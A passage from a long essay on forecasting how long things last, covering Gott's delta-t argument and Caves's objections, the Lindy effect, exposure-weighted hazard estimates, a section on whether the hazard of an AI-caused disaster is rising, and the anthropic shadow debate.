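Across all the leases, the rule is exactly right, and it would be for leases of 3 years or 3,000, because half of the total time that leases run falls in the first half of their terms. But the rule gives 50% in every row, which is correct in only one. For a lease in its last year, the rule's median estimate of the time remaining is about 99 years.

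Gott calculates from population tables that his 95% interval would be right for the lifetimes of 96% of the people alive in 1993. He adds that the success rate is highest for the middle-aged and lower for the very young and very old.

Gott accepts that other methods can be more precise. In May 1993, when Bill Clinton had been president for 127 days, the rule predicted between 3 and 4,953 more days in office. The terms of earlier presidents gave a range of 72 to 4,295 days, and adding the constitutional limits and the chance of re-election narrowed it to between 226 and 2,796. Clinton served another 2,795 days, which was within all three ranges. Gott compares the rule to an early telescope that places an X-ray source inside a large box, and that isn't proved wrong when a later telescope places the source inside a smaller one.

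The comparison suits Clinton but not the leases. The rule gives a 60-year-old lease even odds of lasting another 60 years, but a lease that old can last at most another 40, so the rule's answer is wrong rather than just blurred.

Evidence that age is informative has to come from comparing things of different ages. Gott mentions one such study, in which Henry Bienen and Nicolas van de Walle examined 2,256 world leaders. They found that, of the factors they examined, the time a leader had already spent in power best predicted how long he would stay. This supports a Lindy effect among leaders more directly than Gott's own count, which pools new leaders with long-serving ones.

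### Caves's objection

Caves's main objection is that Gott's rule holds for the whole table of leases, but a forecaster who knows a lease's age is dealing with only one row. If the visitor doesn't know the age of her lease, the delta-t argument is sound, but she can conclude only that the lease is as likely to be in the first half of its life as in the second, which she can't convert into a number of years. Once she learns the age, she can do the conversion, but the even odds no longer follow.

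He illustrates the point with a baseball crowd. Roughly half the spectators are in the first half of their lives, but that doesn't mean a 60-year-old among them has an even chance of reaching 120.

For any distribution of lifetimes, the chance that something of age T lasts a further time t is S(T + t)/S(T), where S(x) is the probability of lasting longer than x. The forecaster starts with her prior beliefs about lifetimes, rules out those shorter than T and rescales the remaining probabilities. Assuming that she arrived at a random moment doesn't change the result. Every forecast therefore depends on a prior about durations, which the delta-t argument doesn't provide.

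In 2000, Caves gave three examples in which the forecaster plainly does have such a prior:

- An atom with a mean life of 20 minutes entered an excited state 15 minutes ago. Gott's rule gives it a 20% chance of staying there for another hour. The true chance is 5%, and the 15 minutes are irrelevant.
- A stranger is celebrating her 50th birthday. The rule gives her an even chance of living past 100 and one chance in three of living past 150.
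- A prisoner knows that a timer will release poison gas after 30 minutes, and wakes to find that it has been running for 20. The rule gives him a two-thirds chance of at least 10 more minutes and an even chance of at least 20. He has exactly 10.

Caves applies the same reasoning to the Wall. If Gott had not known when it was built, he would have been justified in concluding that he had a 50% chance of being in the middle half of its life. But he knew that East Germany had built it in 1961. Caves argues that he should therefore have started from his beliefs about how long such barriers last and ruled out lifetimes under eight years.

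### Six old dogs

Caves wanted to test how far Gott trusted the rule. In late 1999 he asked the members of his department about their dogs, and had a notary certify a list of 24 with their dates of birth. Six were more than ten years old, and under the rule each of these had an even chance of living to twice its age. Caves offered to bet Gott $1,000 on each of the six that it would die before then, at odds of two to one in Gott's favour. If the rule was right, Gott could expect to win $3,000 and had only an 11% chance of losing money overall.

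Gott refused, saying "I don't do bets". He also argued that the rule applied to a dog chosen at random from the list, and that the oldest dogs were special by definition. When Caves contacted the owners in mid-2008, all six dogs had died. None could have doubled its age before December 2009, so Caves would have won all six bets and $6,000.

Gott counts the same list as a success for his rule. All 24 dogs were alive in April 2000, and each had already passed the lower limit of its 95% interval. Only two puppies, Brandy and Koko, were young enough to have any chance of passing the upper limit. He therefore expected a final success rate between 92% and 100%.

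Gott and Caves are both right about the list, but Gott's defence gives up what makes the rule attractive, which is that it can be applied to a single thing whose age is known. Gott says the rule should work for your own dog, because your dog is unlikely to be special. But an owner who knows that her dog is twelve knows that it is old for a dog, so she has reason to think it is special. Caves complains that Gott publishes predictions for particular things of known age but defends the rule only for a whole sample.

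Caves showed that Gott's rule is not universal, but the bets don't settle whether it is reasonable for something with no known precedent. Gott recommends using data on past lifetimes where they exist, as they do for dogs.

### Two calculations for a five-year-old lease

The delta-t argument also has a Bayesian version, in which Caves finds a mistake that is harder to see. Suppose the visitor finds a lease that began five years ago and wants to know whether the lease is short or long.

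She might reason that any given year is a tenth of a short lease's term but only a hundredth of a long one's, so she is ten times as likely to find a lease at this age if it is short. Because the two kinds start equally often, she would begin with even odds and end with odds of 10 to 1 that the lease is short.

But she chose her lease from those now running, and 100 of those 110 are long, so before she learned its age the odds were 10 to 1 that it was long. An age of five years is 10 times as likely for a short lease as for a long one, which brings the odds back to even. A direct count gives the same answer, because the city granted one lease of each kind five years ago and both are still running.

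P. Buch, in a letter to *Nature* in 1994, derived Gott's rule using the first calculation. Let w(L) be the prior density for the total life L. The likelihood of finding the thing at age T is proportional to 1/L, so the posterior is proportional to w(L)/L for every L of at least T. If w(L) is 1/L, the posterior density is

T/L² for L ≥ T,

and the probability that L exceeds T + t is T/(T + t), as Gott's rule requires.

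The 1/L prior is scale-invariant and improper. Buch saw this as a reason to reject the rule. Gott adopted the derivation and replied that an improper prior is harmless if the posterior is a genuine probability distribution. Caves agrees with Gott on this point but thinks the derivation leaves out the second half of the visitor's reasoning.

The chance that something is in progress when somebody arrives is proportional to its total duration L. Multiplying by L cancels the 1/L in the likelihood, so the posterior is w(L) with the durations below T removed. To get Gott's rule, the forecaster now needs a prior of 1/L², which gives the Pareto lifetimes of the median Lindy effect. If she keeps the 1/L prior and includes both factors, the posterior remains improper and she has no usable forecast. Sevilla and Erdil's rule had the same problem with eventless records until they added an imaginary event.

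(Caves writes T for the total life, so in his notation these are the 1/T and 1/T² priors.)

#### Trams and home towns

Gott defends his prior with a puzzle from Harold Jeffreys. A traveller arrives in a foreign town, knowing nothing about its size. Its trams are numbered from 1 upwards, and the first one he sees is number 100. If he gives the possibility that the town has n trams a prior weight of 1/n, he finds an even chance that it has at least 200.

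Now suppose the traveller sees tram 100 in the town where he lives. More people live in large towns, so on Buch and Caves's view he should give large towns extra weight in proportion to n. Gott agrees if the traveller knows how town sizes are distributed. If he doesn't, Gott thinks he should apply the 1/n prior directly to home towns, which gives the same answer as in the foreign town.

The two priors are closer than this dispute suggests. As Caves himself points out, if the lifetimes of things that start have a density of 1/L², those of things in progress have a density of 1/L, because long-lived things are over-represented in proportion to L. A forecaster can therefore reach Gott's rule by being equally ignorant about every scale of duration among things in progress, but not among things that start. As in Keynes's example of density and specific volume, ignorance doesn't determine which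 description she should use.

The choice matters more when she has an opinion about how long humanity will last. Suppose she thinks it is equally likely to last one million or 100 million years in total. Gott says that such an opinion concerns a species already known to exist, so it already includes the extra weight for long lives. He would still count the likelihood of finding humanity at its present age, which changes the odds to 100 to 1 in favour of the shorter life. On Caves's analysis the odds stay even, because humanity's age rules out neither duration. Gott's adjustment would be right for someone who formed her opinion without knowing humanity's age. Most people know it roughly, so the adjustment risks using the same evidence twice.

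### Identifiable time scales

Caves concludes that Gott's rule is the best available when the forecaster can't identify any time scale, meaning a typical duration that affects when the thing might end. For a person, the obvious time scale is the human lifespan. A new play has several, including how long its backers will support a show that loses money. If the play becomes established, the important one is the decade or more over which tastes change.

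He uses *Nature* to show how much a time scale can matter. A journal that has survived its early years may depend on the people who run it and read it, so he tries a constant hazard with a mean life of 60 years. He also tries a compromise in which the hazard falls with age, but more slowly than Gott's rule implies.

| *Nature*'s chance, in 1993, of lasting | Gott's rule | Falling hazard with a 60-year scale | Constant hazard with a 60-year mean |
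|---|---|---|---|
| Another 123 years | 50% | 31% | 13% |
| Another 492 years | 20% | 3% | 0.03% |
| Another 1,107 years | 10% | 0.2% | Practically zero |

Caves doesn't claim that either of his columns is right. The 60-year figure is a guess, and he thinks a journal's accounts and subscription figures would be a better guide than any of the three columns. But the columns differ most on very long survival, where Gott's 95% intervals are least likely to be tested. *Cats* provided a test of sorts. On 30 November 1999, after 6,263 days, it had a 20% chance under the rule of running for at least another 68 years, but it closed 285 days later.

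When Caves wrote in 2008, the Chicago Cubs, another baseball team, had not won the World Series since 1908. They won it in 2016, but the rule had given them an even chance of waiting at least another 99 years. If all 30 teams had an equal chance each season, the probability of waiting that long would be 3.5%. Players, managers and owners all change much faster than once a century, so a team has many opportunities to improve.

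The rule errs in the opposite direction for young things that normally last. It gives a healthy one-month-old baby a 2.5% chance of dying within a day. Crooked Timber's *Against the Copernicans* (2007) makes a similar complaint about the World Wide Web, which was then about 15 years old. The rule gave the Web less than an even chance of surviving until around 2025, and *Against the Copernicans* invited readers who believed this to bet on it. The Web's survival is only weak evidence against the rule, which gave it nearly even odds, but by 2007 people had much better evidence about the Web's prospects than its age.

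Gott's own condition for using the 1/L prior is that he doesn't know the time scale, and he doesn't claim that none exists. This would allow the rule in many more cases, since a forecaster seldom knows the scale exactly. Caves has the stronger argument for most of the things on Gott's list, because even a rough scale, such as a human generation, makes the chance of a journal lasting another thousand years look much lower than one in ten.

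The human species is a harder case. Gott says his rule may be the best available because we have no lifetimes for other intelligent species. Yet he also cites the average lifetime of mammal species, two million years, which provides a time scale but may be the wrong one for a species with advanced technology. Caves thinks humanity's survival probably depends on what people do now and in the future, which no universal rule can predict.

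### Whether the thing has to end

The philosophers Monton and Roush (2001) argued in *Gott's Doomsday Argument* that Gott's predictions are weaker than they look, that he has no justification for assuming that the human race will end, that some versions of his argument conflict with Bayesian updating, and that the argument is self-refuting.

The derivation of the delta-t argument assumes that the thing being observed will end. The fraction r = T/L makes sense only if L is finite, and nobody can pick a moment uniformly at random from an endless stretch of time. The argument therefore can't be evidence that a thing will end. It can be used only to estimate when the end is likely to come, if there is one.

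This hardly matters for dogs and Broadway shows, but it matters a great deal for anything that might last forever, a possibility that Haldane's rule allows. If a forecaster gives the human race a 10% chance of lasting forever and applies Gott's rule to the other 90%, the chance that it outlasts Gott's upper limit of 7.8 million years rises from 2.5% to about 12%.

Gott answers the objection using the musical *Cats*, whose slogan was "Now and Forever". If the show ran forever, nearly everyone who ever saw it would see it when it was almost as old as the universe. In 1993 it was far younger than that, so its audience that year would have been very special. He uses the same reasoning to argue that intelligent life from Earth is unlikely to last forever.

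This reply is not convincing, because it spreads observers evenly over an infinite future, which the objection showed to be impossible. It would also lead early observers of something permanent to reject its permanence, no matter how good their other evidence was.

Applying the rule to everything also leads to contradictions. Suppose two plays both opened 100 days ago and their fates are independent. The rule gives each a 50% chance of running for another 100 days, so the chance that both do is 25%. But "both plays are running" has also been true for 100 days, so the rule gives it a 50% chance of staying true for another 100. The forecaster has to decide whether to apply the rule to each play or to the pair, and she can't decide by age because it is the same for both. The same problem arises for anything with several parts that can fail.

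Monton later changed his mind, and in January 2005 he added a note to the paper saying that Gott's argument was "mostly right" and that Gott's way of predicting future duration from present age is reasonable when there is no other information. He and the philosopher Brian Kierland defended the method in a 2006 article. Gott reports one of their examples, in which an astronaut lands on a planet of geysers she knows nothing about. A clock in front of each geyser shows how long it has been erupting. Monton and Kierland think she should expect a geyser that has been erupting for ten minutes to stop sooner than one that has been erupting for ten years.

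That seems right, but it supports a much weaker claim than the exact rule. Any broad prior over durations will make the astronaut expect the older geyser to keep going longer, but giving it an even chance of doubling its age requires the 1/L² prior. She also wouldn't stay ignorant for long. If she walked past fifty geysers and no clock read more than twenty minutes, she would have a time scale and should stop using the rule.

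Caves largely agrees with this limited defence about the forecast, since he also recommends the rule to someone who knows of no time scale. But he disagrees with Monton and Kierland about what justifies the rule. He thinks the justification comes entirely from the prior, not from the random moment of observation.

### The uninformative observer

Even the rule's calibration depends on an observer whose time of arrival gives no clue to how much of the thing's life is over. Whatever the thing's total lifespan, she must be equally likely to arrive at any moment of it. Sober (2003) argues in *An empirical critique of two versions of the doomsday argument* that this assumption is a factual claim about how an observation comes about, so it can be tested, and he reports that the tests count against it.

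Gott's counts of shows and leaders also test the assumption that the observer arrives at a random time. They came out well because the publication date of a physics paper is unrelated to the theatre season or elections. He suggests using the arrival of a magazine in the same way, to forecast how long the company you work for or a relationship will last, but many real forecasters make their observations at less random times.

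Gott's rule does not apply to observers who come because something is beginning or ending, since they do not arrive at a random point in its life. Gott says he would not use it at a wedding, because the guests are there to see the marriage begin. Five hours after the ceremony, the rule would give the couple an even chance of separating within another five hours. At a farewell performance, it would overestimate the time remaining, because the audience has come to see the end. Gott also excludes the universe, because intelligent observers could appear only long after it began.

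Others ask the question because something has just changed. People seldom wonder how long a bank will last until they hear that it is in trouble. Suppose a reporter looks into a show only after its ticket sales collapse, which always happens in the last tenth of its run. The time left is then at most a ninth of the time already run. The rule gives that outcome a probability of 10%, so its forecasts will be far too optimistic for every show she covers.

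*Please remember to return your library books before then* applies this objection to humanity. People in 5000 BC did not have the mathematics to make Gott's forecast, so the time when someone makes it is not independent of the species' age. In an extreme case, a species might be able to do the calculation only in the first and last 2.5% of its existence, and its 95% intervals would then always be wrong.

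Gott's partial answer is that most people are born when the population is large, and people make discoveries, so a typical person should expect to live in a century with many discoveries and is not special for doing so. But this answer assumes that the observer is a random person, while the figures of 5,100 and 7.8 million years assume that the observer lives at a random moment. The population has grown so much that these assumptions are very different.

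The assumption also fails when one observer keeps forecasting the same thing. Suppose someone watches a 100-year lease from beginning to end without knowing its length, and uses the rule every year to estimate the chance that it will end within ten years. Her estimate is 91% when the lease is one year old, 50% at ten years, 17% at 50 and 10% at 90, when it has ten years left. The estimate falls steadily as the end approaches, even though the lease has no chance of ending within ten years until it is 90 years old.

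Averaged over the lease's life, her 95% intervals are right 95% of the time, but the errors cluster at its start and end. If she can afford only one costly precaution, and takes it when the lease seems more likely than not to end within ten years, she will take it when the lease is one year old, 89 years too early.

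## One formula from three arguments, and what happens when the hazard changes

Laplace's rule in continuous time, the median Lindy effect and Gott's delta-t argument all give something of age T a T/(T + t) chance of lasting a further time t. All three depend on the same beliefs about lifetimes, expressed in different ways, so their agreement is no reason to trust the formula more.

### Three routes to the same formula

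Sevilla and Erdil assume a constant hazard λ of unknown size. With their imaginary event included, every value of λ is equally likely beforehand. After a time T without an event, the posterior density of λ is T × e^(−λT), and the chance of no event for a further time t is

∫₀^∞ e^(−λt) × T e^(−λT) dλ = T/(T + t).

The median Lindy effect gives the same formula because, as shown earlier, its survival function is proportional to 1/age. Gott's argument gives it because the fraction of the thing's life that has passed is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1.

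Gott's argument seems to stand apart, since it mentions neither a hazard nor a distribution of lifetimes. But Caves showed that a forecaster who knows the thing's age gets this answer only if her prior for the total lifetime L is proportional to 1/L². Sevilla and Erdil's rule contains the same prior. If every constant hazard is equally likely, the density of lifetimes of length L is proportional to

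∫₀^∞ λ e^(−λL) dλ = 1/L².

Integrating 1/L² over all lifetimes L longer than x gives 1/x, which is the survival function of the median Lindy effect. The three forecasts therefore come from the same distribution, although the arguments for it make different assumptions.

| Argument | Process | Prior | Observer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Laplace's rule in continuous time, no events | Constant hazard of unknown size | Every hazard equally likely, after adding one imaginary event | Plays no part |
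| Median Lindy effect | Hazard of 1/age, either in the thing itself or in the forecaster's estimate | Pareto lifetimes with an exponent of 1 | Plays no part |
| Gott's delta-t argument | Anything that eventually ends | None if the age is unknown; 1/L² if it is known | Arrives at a random moment in the thing's life |

### Why the agreement proves little

Agreement between arguments is good evidence only if the arguments could fail independently. Suppose a parliament has sat for three years and the law limits its term to five. The formula gives it an even chance of sitting for at least three more years, which is impossible. All three derivations lead to this error because none of them accounts for the legal limit.

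All three arguments assume that no duration is special, so the chance that a thing doubles its age can't depend on how old it is. Ord remarks that Gott's Bayesian derivation depends on "knowing exactly nothing" else about the thing, and that further information will usually spoil the result.

The absence of a time scale leads only to the general Pareto formula, (T/(T + t))^α. Each argument needs a further assumption to make α equal to 1, which gives T/(T + t).

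Sevilla and Erdil get an α of 1 by adding exactly one imaginary event. They recommend adding it to every record, because adding it only to records that contain no events would give a region with no earthquakes the same forecast as a region with one. In the strict Lindy effect, α is 1 only because the definition uses the median instead of the mean. Caves gets 1 by requiring that the joint prior for a thing's past and future duration stay the same when the unit of time changes.

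### Counting exposure instead of years

The formula also treats every year alike. Ord notes that a version of the Lindy effect can appear in other quantities that accumulate, such as the number of people who have bought an album. If a buyer has no reason to think she is early or late in the order of purchases, there is an even chance that at least as many people will buy the album after her as before. To convert this into a forecast in years, she also needs to know how fast the album is selling. If sales double every year, about as many people will buy it next year as have bought it so far, whether it came out five years ago or fifty.

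The same is true of accidents. Suppose a new model of aircraft has flown for ten years without a crash. Exposure is the accumulated opportunity for an event to occur. Crashes happen on flights, so the number of flights measures exposure better than the number of years does. Let g(u) be the known number of flights per year at time u, and let k be the chance of a crash per flight, which is constant but unknown. The hazard is then k × g(u).

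Let A be the total number of flights so far and B the number that airlines will make during the forecast period. The likelihood of no crash so far is e^(−kA). If every value of k was equally likely beforehand, its posterior density is A × e^(−kA), and the chance of no crash during the forecast period is

∫₀^∞ e^(−kB) × A e^(−kA) dk = A/(A + B).

This is past exposure (A) divided by past plus future exposure (A + B). If the number of flights per year never changes, A and B are proportional to T and t, and the result is T/(T + t) again.

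The forecaster no longer has to assume a constant hazard per year, but she still has to assume a constant risk per flight. She also still uses the flat prior, which often makes rare events look too likely. An insurer would base the prior on the crash rates of similar aircraft.

### When exposure doubles or halves every year

Two invented cases show how much a changing exposure matters.

In the first, the number of flights has long doubled every year. If last year's flights count as 1 unit, the year before counts as 1/2, the year before that as 1/4, and so on, which adds up to 2. The next three years will bring 2 + 4 + 8 = 14 units. The chance of no crash in those years is

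2 / (2 + 14) = 1/8.

After ten quiet years, the plain formula gives 10/13, or 77%. After a hundred, it gives 97%, but the exposure formula still gives 1/8, because flights from the distant past add almost nothing to the total. The forecaster's estimate of the risk per flight halves every year while the number of flights doubles, so her estimate of the yearly hazard stays at 0.69.

In the second case, airlines are retiring the aircraft, and the number of flights has halved every year for ten years. If last year counts as 1 unit, the first year counts as 512, and the total is 1,023. All future flights together come to 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + ... = 1 unit. The chance that this aircraft never crashes is therefore

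1,023 / (1,023 + 1) ≈ 99.9%.

With the plain formula, the chance that an event never happens is zero, however long it has gone without happening. But Ord explains in a footnote that if the total hazard stays below some limit, the thing may last forever, and the chance of this rises with age. In this example the chance is 50% after one quiet year, 97% after five and 99.9% after ten.

The next table compares four ten-year records with no events. The second-to-last column assumes that exposure stays at last year's level, and the last column assumes that it keeps changing at the same rate.

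| Exposure each year | Past exposure, in years at last year's level | Chance of three more quiet years if exposure stays level | If the trend continues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | 10 | 77% | 77% |
| Grows by 20% | 5.0 | 63% | 54% |
| Doubles | 2.0 | 40% | 12.5% |
| Halves | 1,023 | 99.7% | 99.9% |

Even if growth stopped today, ten years of exposure that doubled every year would equal only two years at the present level. Someone who counted calendar years would be far too reassured by such a record.

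The opposite mistake is to assume that the hazard must have grown because something else did. Suppose that after one quiet year a forecaster gives equal odds to a constant hazard and to one that doubles every year. The chance of nine more quiet years is 1 in 10 if the hazard is constant and 1 in 1,023 if it doubles. If those nine years do pass quietly, they favour the constant hazard by about 100 to 1, and she should put the chance of three more quiet years at 76%, close to the plain formula's answer. This result relies on the flat prior, which makes an early crash likely if the hazard doubles. If she had good reason to think the risk per flight was tiny from the start, ten quiet years would be likely in either case and would hardly help her choose between the two.

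### Is the hazard from AI rising?

Suppose the event is a disaster of unprecedented scale caused by an AI system. Several things that might affect its hazard are growing quickly. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports METR's latest measurements of the length of tasks, mostly in software, that AI models can complete with a 50% success rate. That length is doubling about every 3.6 months. It was about an hour in March 2025, and the best public models now reach up to 27 hours.

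Computing capacity is still growing fast, though more slowly than during a surge in 2023. Josh You's *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months*, which Epoch AI published in October, estimates that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. The growth rate also depends on the measure. Jason Li's *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* estimates that the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while raw computing power grew 2.6-fold.

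Neither task length nor computing capacity measures hazard. A model that can complete longer tasks may be more dangerous or more dependable, and a new chip may run a chatbot, a weapon or a safety test. If these figures were used as exposure anyway, the estimate would depend heavily on which one was chosen. If the hazard had long grown in proportion to chip sales and continued to do so, the chance of three more quiet years would be about 6%. The chance would be 1% if the hazard had instead kept pace with the capacity to run agents, and 0.1% if it had kept pace with task length.

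The same growth figures can support very different forecasts, depending on what counts as a trial. Davidson counted each 1% increase in compute as one trial, so if compute doubles every year, every year contains the same number of trials and ten quiet years give 77% again. His method suits an event that will happen when compute reaches some unknown level, while counting total use suits accidents that could happen whenever somebody runs a system. Nobody knows which of these a disaster caused by AI would resemble more.

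Task length is an uneven measure even of what AI can do. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalysed METR's results for 228 tasks and 26 AI systems, and found that tasks that take a person 2 minutes are nearly as hard for AI as those that take 30. Going from 3-minute to 30-minute tasks is therefore much easier for AI than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. If the same proportional increase in task length doesn't always add the same difficulty, there is little reason to expect it to add the same danger.

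#### Reasons to expect a rising hazard

More capable systems can do harmful things that earlier ones could not. More use gives them more opportunities to go wrong. With greater autonomy, a mistake can go further before a person notices it, because an agent that works for hours without supervision can take many steps after its first error.

The hazard also depends on who has access to capable models. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, describe a controlled test of GLM 5.3, an open-weight model that people can download and run themselves. It hacked six versions of the Firefox web browser for about $1,000 each, using security fixes that had not yet reached users to work out the attacks. At that price, many more people could attempt such attacks, and a developer can't withdraw a model once others have copies of it.

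#### Reasons to expect a slower rise or a fall

AI may be less useful in real work than in tests, which would slow the growth of exposure. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compares estimates based on benchmark scores with data from inside OpenAI and Google. The estimated length of tasks that AI completes 80% of the time is 33 times the length in OpenAI's data and 41 times the length in Google's. Naam also finds that OpenAI's figure grew much more slowly between June and October than the benchmark trend implied. The comparison covers only two companies, and Naam complains that Anthropic, which may be further ahead, has not published equally detailed data.

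Slow adoption is another reason. Narayanan and Kapoor compared AI with electricity and the internet in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) expect capabilities to keep improving quickly, but think the speed of human and organisational change will limit how fast AI transforms society. For example, AI may well speed up drug discovery, but clinical trials would still take years unless regulators found a way to shorten them.

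They also see a growing gap between AI's abilities on tasks with easily checked answers and on open-ended tasks. When they had AI agents attempt open-ended research, expert reviewers firmly rejected the resulting papers. Kinniment and colleagues' evidence is less reassuring, because they also find improvement on hard-to-score tasks.

The argument from slow adoption applies best to dangers that come from relying on AI in hospitals, banks or power grids. It applies less to misuse, because an attacker doesn't have to wait for institutions to reorganise. Kapoor and colleagues themselves expect highly capable models to remain widely available. They conclude that society needs much more resilience, meaning the ability to withstand harm when other defences fail, and call it the most neglected part of managing AI risk.

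Safeguards can also reduce the risk per use. If use doubles every year and developers halve the risk per use each year, the yearly hazard stays constant and the plain formula applies again. To keep the hazard constant, they would have to cut the risk per use by 60% a year if use grew as fast as chip sales, and by 78% a year if it grew as fast as the capacity to run agents. Small incidents help developers and regulators find out what needs fixing, so a record of many minor failures and no disaster may mean that they are learning. If the failures are becoming more serious, it may equally mean that a disaster is getting closer.

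On this evidence, advanced AI is quite different from the aircraft that airlines are retiring, because its use and capability are both rising and nobody has shown that safeguards are improving fast enough to offset this. A forecaster should count the early quiet years for less than the recent ones. But the evidence doesn't justify the 1/8 from the doubling case, which requires the hazard to double every year. To estimate the trend in the hazard, she would need counts of serious incidents and near misses per unit of use, collected the same way each year.

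### When the hazard jumps

The exposure formula can handle a gradual change in the hazard, but it has trouble with a sudden one. Decades of carrying cars safely do not establish that a bridge can carry a 60-tonne lorry. Another thousand cars would add to the bridge's exposure but give engineers almost no evidence about whether it can carry the lorry.

Fully automating AI research could be such a threshold. Lifland and colleagues expect companies to come close to it in 2027. The danger would be greater if AI systems then improved themselves so quickly that people had little time to test each new version.

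Whether progress would accelerate like that is uncertain. In *Updates from METR report*, Davidson (2026) describes a feedback loop in which better AI does more research, which leads to better AI. He thinks METR's recent findings make such an acceleration moderately more likely. AI labour has already roughly doubled the speed of progress without a shortage of computing power holding it back. He takes this to rule out the strongest versions of the view that such shortages would prevent an acceleration. But a shortage could still slow research later, and some improvements may appear only in larger training runs. He calls an intelligence explosion "far from inevitable".

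If a forecaster knew how much the threshold would multiply the hazard, she could still use the exposure formula. Suppose the hazard has been constant for ten quiet years and then rises tenfold. The next three years contain as much exposure as thirty earlier ones, so the chance of three more quiet years is 10/(10 + 30), or 25%. If the hazard rises a hundredfold, the chance is 10/(10 + 300), or about 3%. Some thresholds lower the hazard instead. If engineers reinforce the bridge and cut its hazard to a tenth, the chance of three more quiet years rises from 77% to 97%.

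Usually she doesn't know the multiplier, and in the extreme case the new hazard is unrelated to the old one. Relevant past exposure is then zero, so the formula gives 0/(0 + B), which implies that the event is certain to happen immediately. This conclusion is unjustified. It follows from the flat prior, which allows hazards of any size, and there is no relevant record to rule out the high ones. Using the old record would reassure her without good reason. She needs a new first-trial probability for the period after the threshold, based on how the new systems work and how they behave in tests.

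## When only survivors can read the record

A town may have gone a century without an earthquake, but if one had struck, most of its people would have lived to record it. If humanity had died out, though, nobody would be left to count the years. Every generation that looks back therefore finds an unbroken record of survival, whether the risk was tiny or its ancestors were extremely lucky. This is an observation selection effect, a distortion that arises when some outcomes would leave nobody to record them.

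Suppose a forecaster thinks the annual risk of human extinction has always been either 1 in 1,000,000 or 1 in 100,000, and gives the two equal odds. Humans have existed for about 200,000 years. Their chances of lasting that long were

e^(−0.2) ≈ 0.82 at the lower risk and e^(−2) ≈ 0.14 at the higher one.

If survival counts as evidence, it favours the lower risk by six to one. The forecaster then gives the lower risk an 86% probability, and humanity a 72% chance of lasting another 200,000 years. But she might reason that she could only have found a record of survival. In that case the record has a likelihood of 1 under both hypotheses, the odds stay even, and the chance of another 200,000 years is 48%.

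### The anthropic shadow

Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom (2010), in *Anthropic Shadow*, argue that the historical record makes catastrophes that could have killed us look rarer than they are. In their simplest model, a catastrophe has a chance P of occurring in a given period, and humanity has a chance Q of surviving it. Among the histories that leave survivors, the share that contain the catastrophe is

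PQ / (1 − P + PQ).

Ćirković and colleagues give the example of a volcanic eruption as large as that of Toba in Sumatra, 74,000 years ago. Suppose such an eruption has an even chance of happening in any million years, and humans have one chance in ten of surviving it. Only one in eleven of the million-year histories with survivors then contains an eruption. The true chance is 5.5 times as high as that frequency, and this ratio grows without limit as the chance of survival approaches zero. They conclude that we should have "no confidence" in history-based estimates of the chance of events that would certainly wipe us out.

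They apply this only to poorly understood hazards, such as asteroid impacts and supervolcanoes, that could have destroyed our species or its ancestors and whose frequency scientists estimate mainly from traces on Earth. They exclude collisions with black holes because astronomers can estimate that risk from what they know of our part of the galaxy.

Ćirković and colleagues see a possible sign of the anthropic shadow in the dates of known impact craters, because none of the very large ones are recent. But very large impacts are rare, and the recent past is short compared with the rest of the record, so this pattern would probably appear even without a selection effect.

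Ćirković and colleagues also criticise a well-known argument that particle colliders are safe. In 1983 the physicists Piet Hut and Martin Rees pointed out that cosmic rays with more energy than any collider could produce had been hitting the Earth and Moon for about 4.5 billion years without destroying them. Ćirković and colleagues reply that this record is not reassuring, because nobody would be here if a cosmic ray had set off such a disaster.

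### Why survival counts as evidence

Thomas (2024) accepts in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow* that survivors tend to find fewer past catastrophes than the true rate would suggest. But survival is also evidence that the rate is low, and he shows that the two effects cancel.

Suppose the inhabitants of a planet find traces of exactly one giant eruption in the past eleven million-year periods. They know that any such eruption has a 90% chance of killing everyone, and they want to know whether the chance of an eruption per period is 1/2 or 1/11.

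| Evidence | Probability if the chance is 1/2 | Probability if the chance is 1/11 | Odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Life survived all eleven periods | 0.14% | 39% | 281 to 1 for 1/11 |
| There was exactly one eruption, given that life survived | 39% | 9.9% | 3.9 to 1 for 1/2 |
| Both together | 0.054% | 3.9% | 72 to 1 for 1/11 |

Someone who took survival for granted would conclude that eruptions are probably common. If she treats survival as evidence, the odds are 72 to 1 that they are rare. The odds would be the same if eruptions were harmless, because the chance of surviving one eruption is 10% however often eruptions happen. The inhabitants can therefore use the observed frequency without correcting for survival.

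Thomas finds the exact position of Ćirković and colleagues hard to decipher, but he reads them as neglecting the evidence that survival provides. He applies the same reasoning to events that nobody could survive. The observed frequency of such events is always zero, which is probably an underestimate. The observed frequency of heads is probably an underestimate too when a coin has landed tails 1,000 times in a row, but in both cases the long record is good evidence that the true chance is close to zero.

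A fishing net is a common analogy for the shadow. Someone whose net has six-inch holes learns nothing about whether the pond has small fish from catching only large ones. Thomas points out that this depends on why the net has such large holes. If somebody designed it to catch every fish in the pond, the size of the holes is evidence that there are no small fish.

*Against Anthropic Shadow* (Toby Crisford, 2022) tests the idea of guaranteed survival on a game of Russian roulette. One gun fires 999 times in 1,000 and the other fires once in 1,000. A player picks a gun at random, pulls the trigger and survives. If she thinks her survival is no evidence of which gun she has, she has no reason to keep it for a second round. But players who keep their gun survive both rounds about half the time, while those who switch survive both only about one time in 1,000, because they must use the dangerous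 gun once.

Jonas Moss, who had defended the opposite view in the comments, conceded that it looked incoherent to assume survival when learning about the guns but not when choosing between them. He was still uneasy about treating non-existence as something a person could have observed.

Will Howard raised a similar objection in the comments on Rose (2024), a forum post also called *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow*. In his game, a player draws balls from a jar and loses if one is red. A player who lasts long enough can choose between one more draw and a fixed 10% risk of losing. Howard thought that ordinary updating would mislead these players, since none of them would have seen a red ball. He then simulated the game, found that ordinary updating gave the best strategy, and withdrew the objection.

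### What each position assumes about observers

Thomas imagines a Martian, Jill, who studies the Earth's record from a planet that faces no such danger. Jill would have existed even if everyone on Earth had died, so she can clearly treat their survival as evidence. Jack, who lives on Earth, knows the same history and odds. The only relevant difference in what they know is that each knows which of the two they are.

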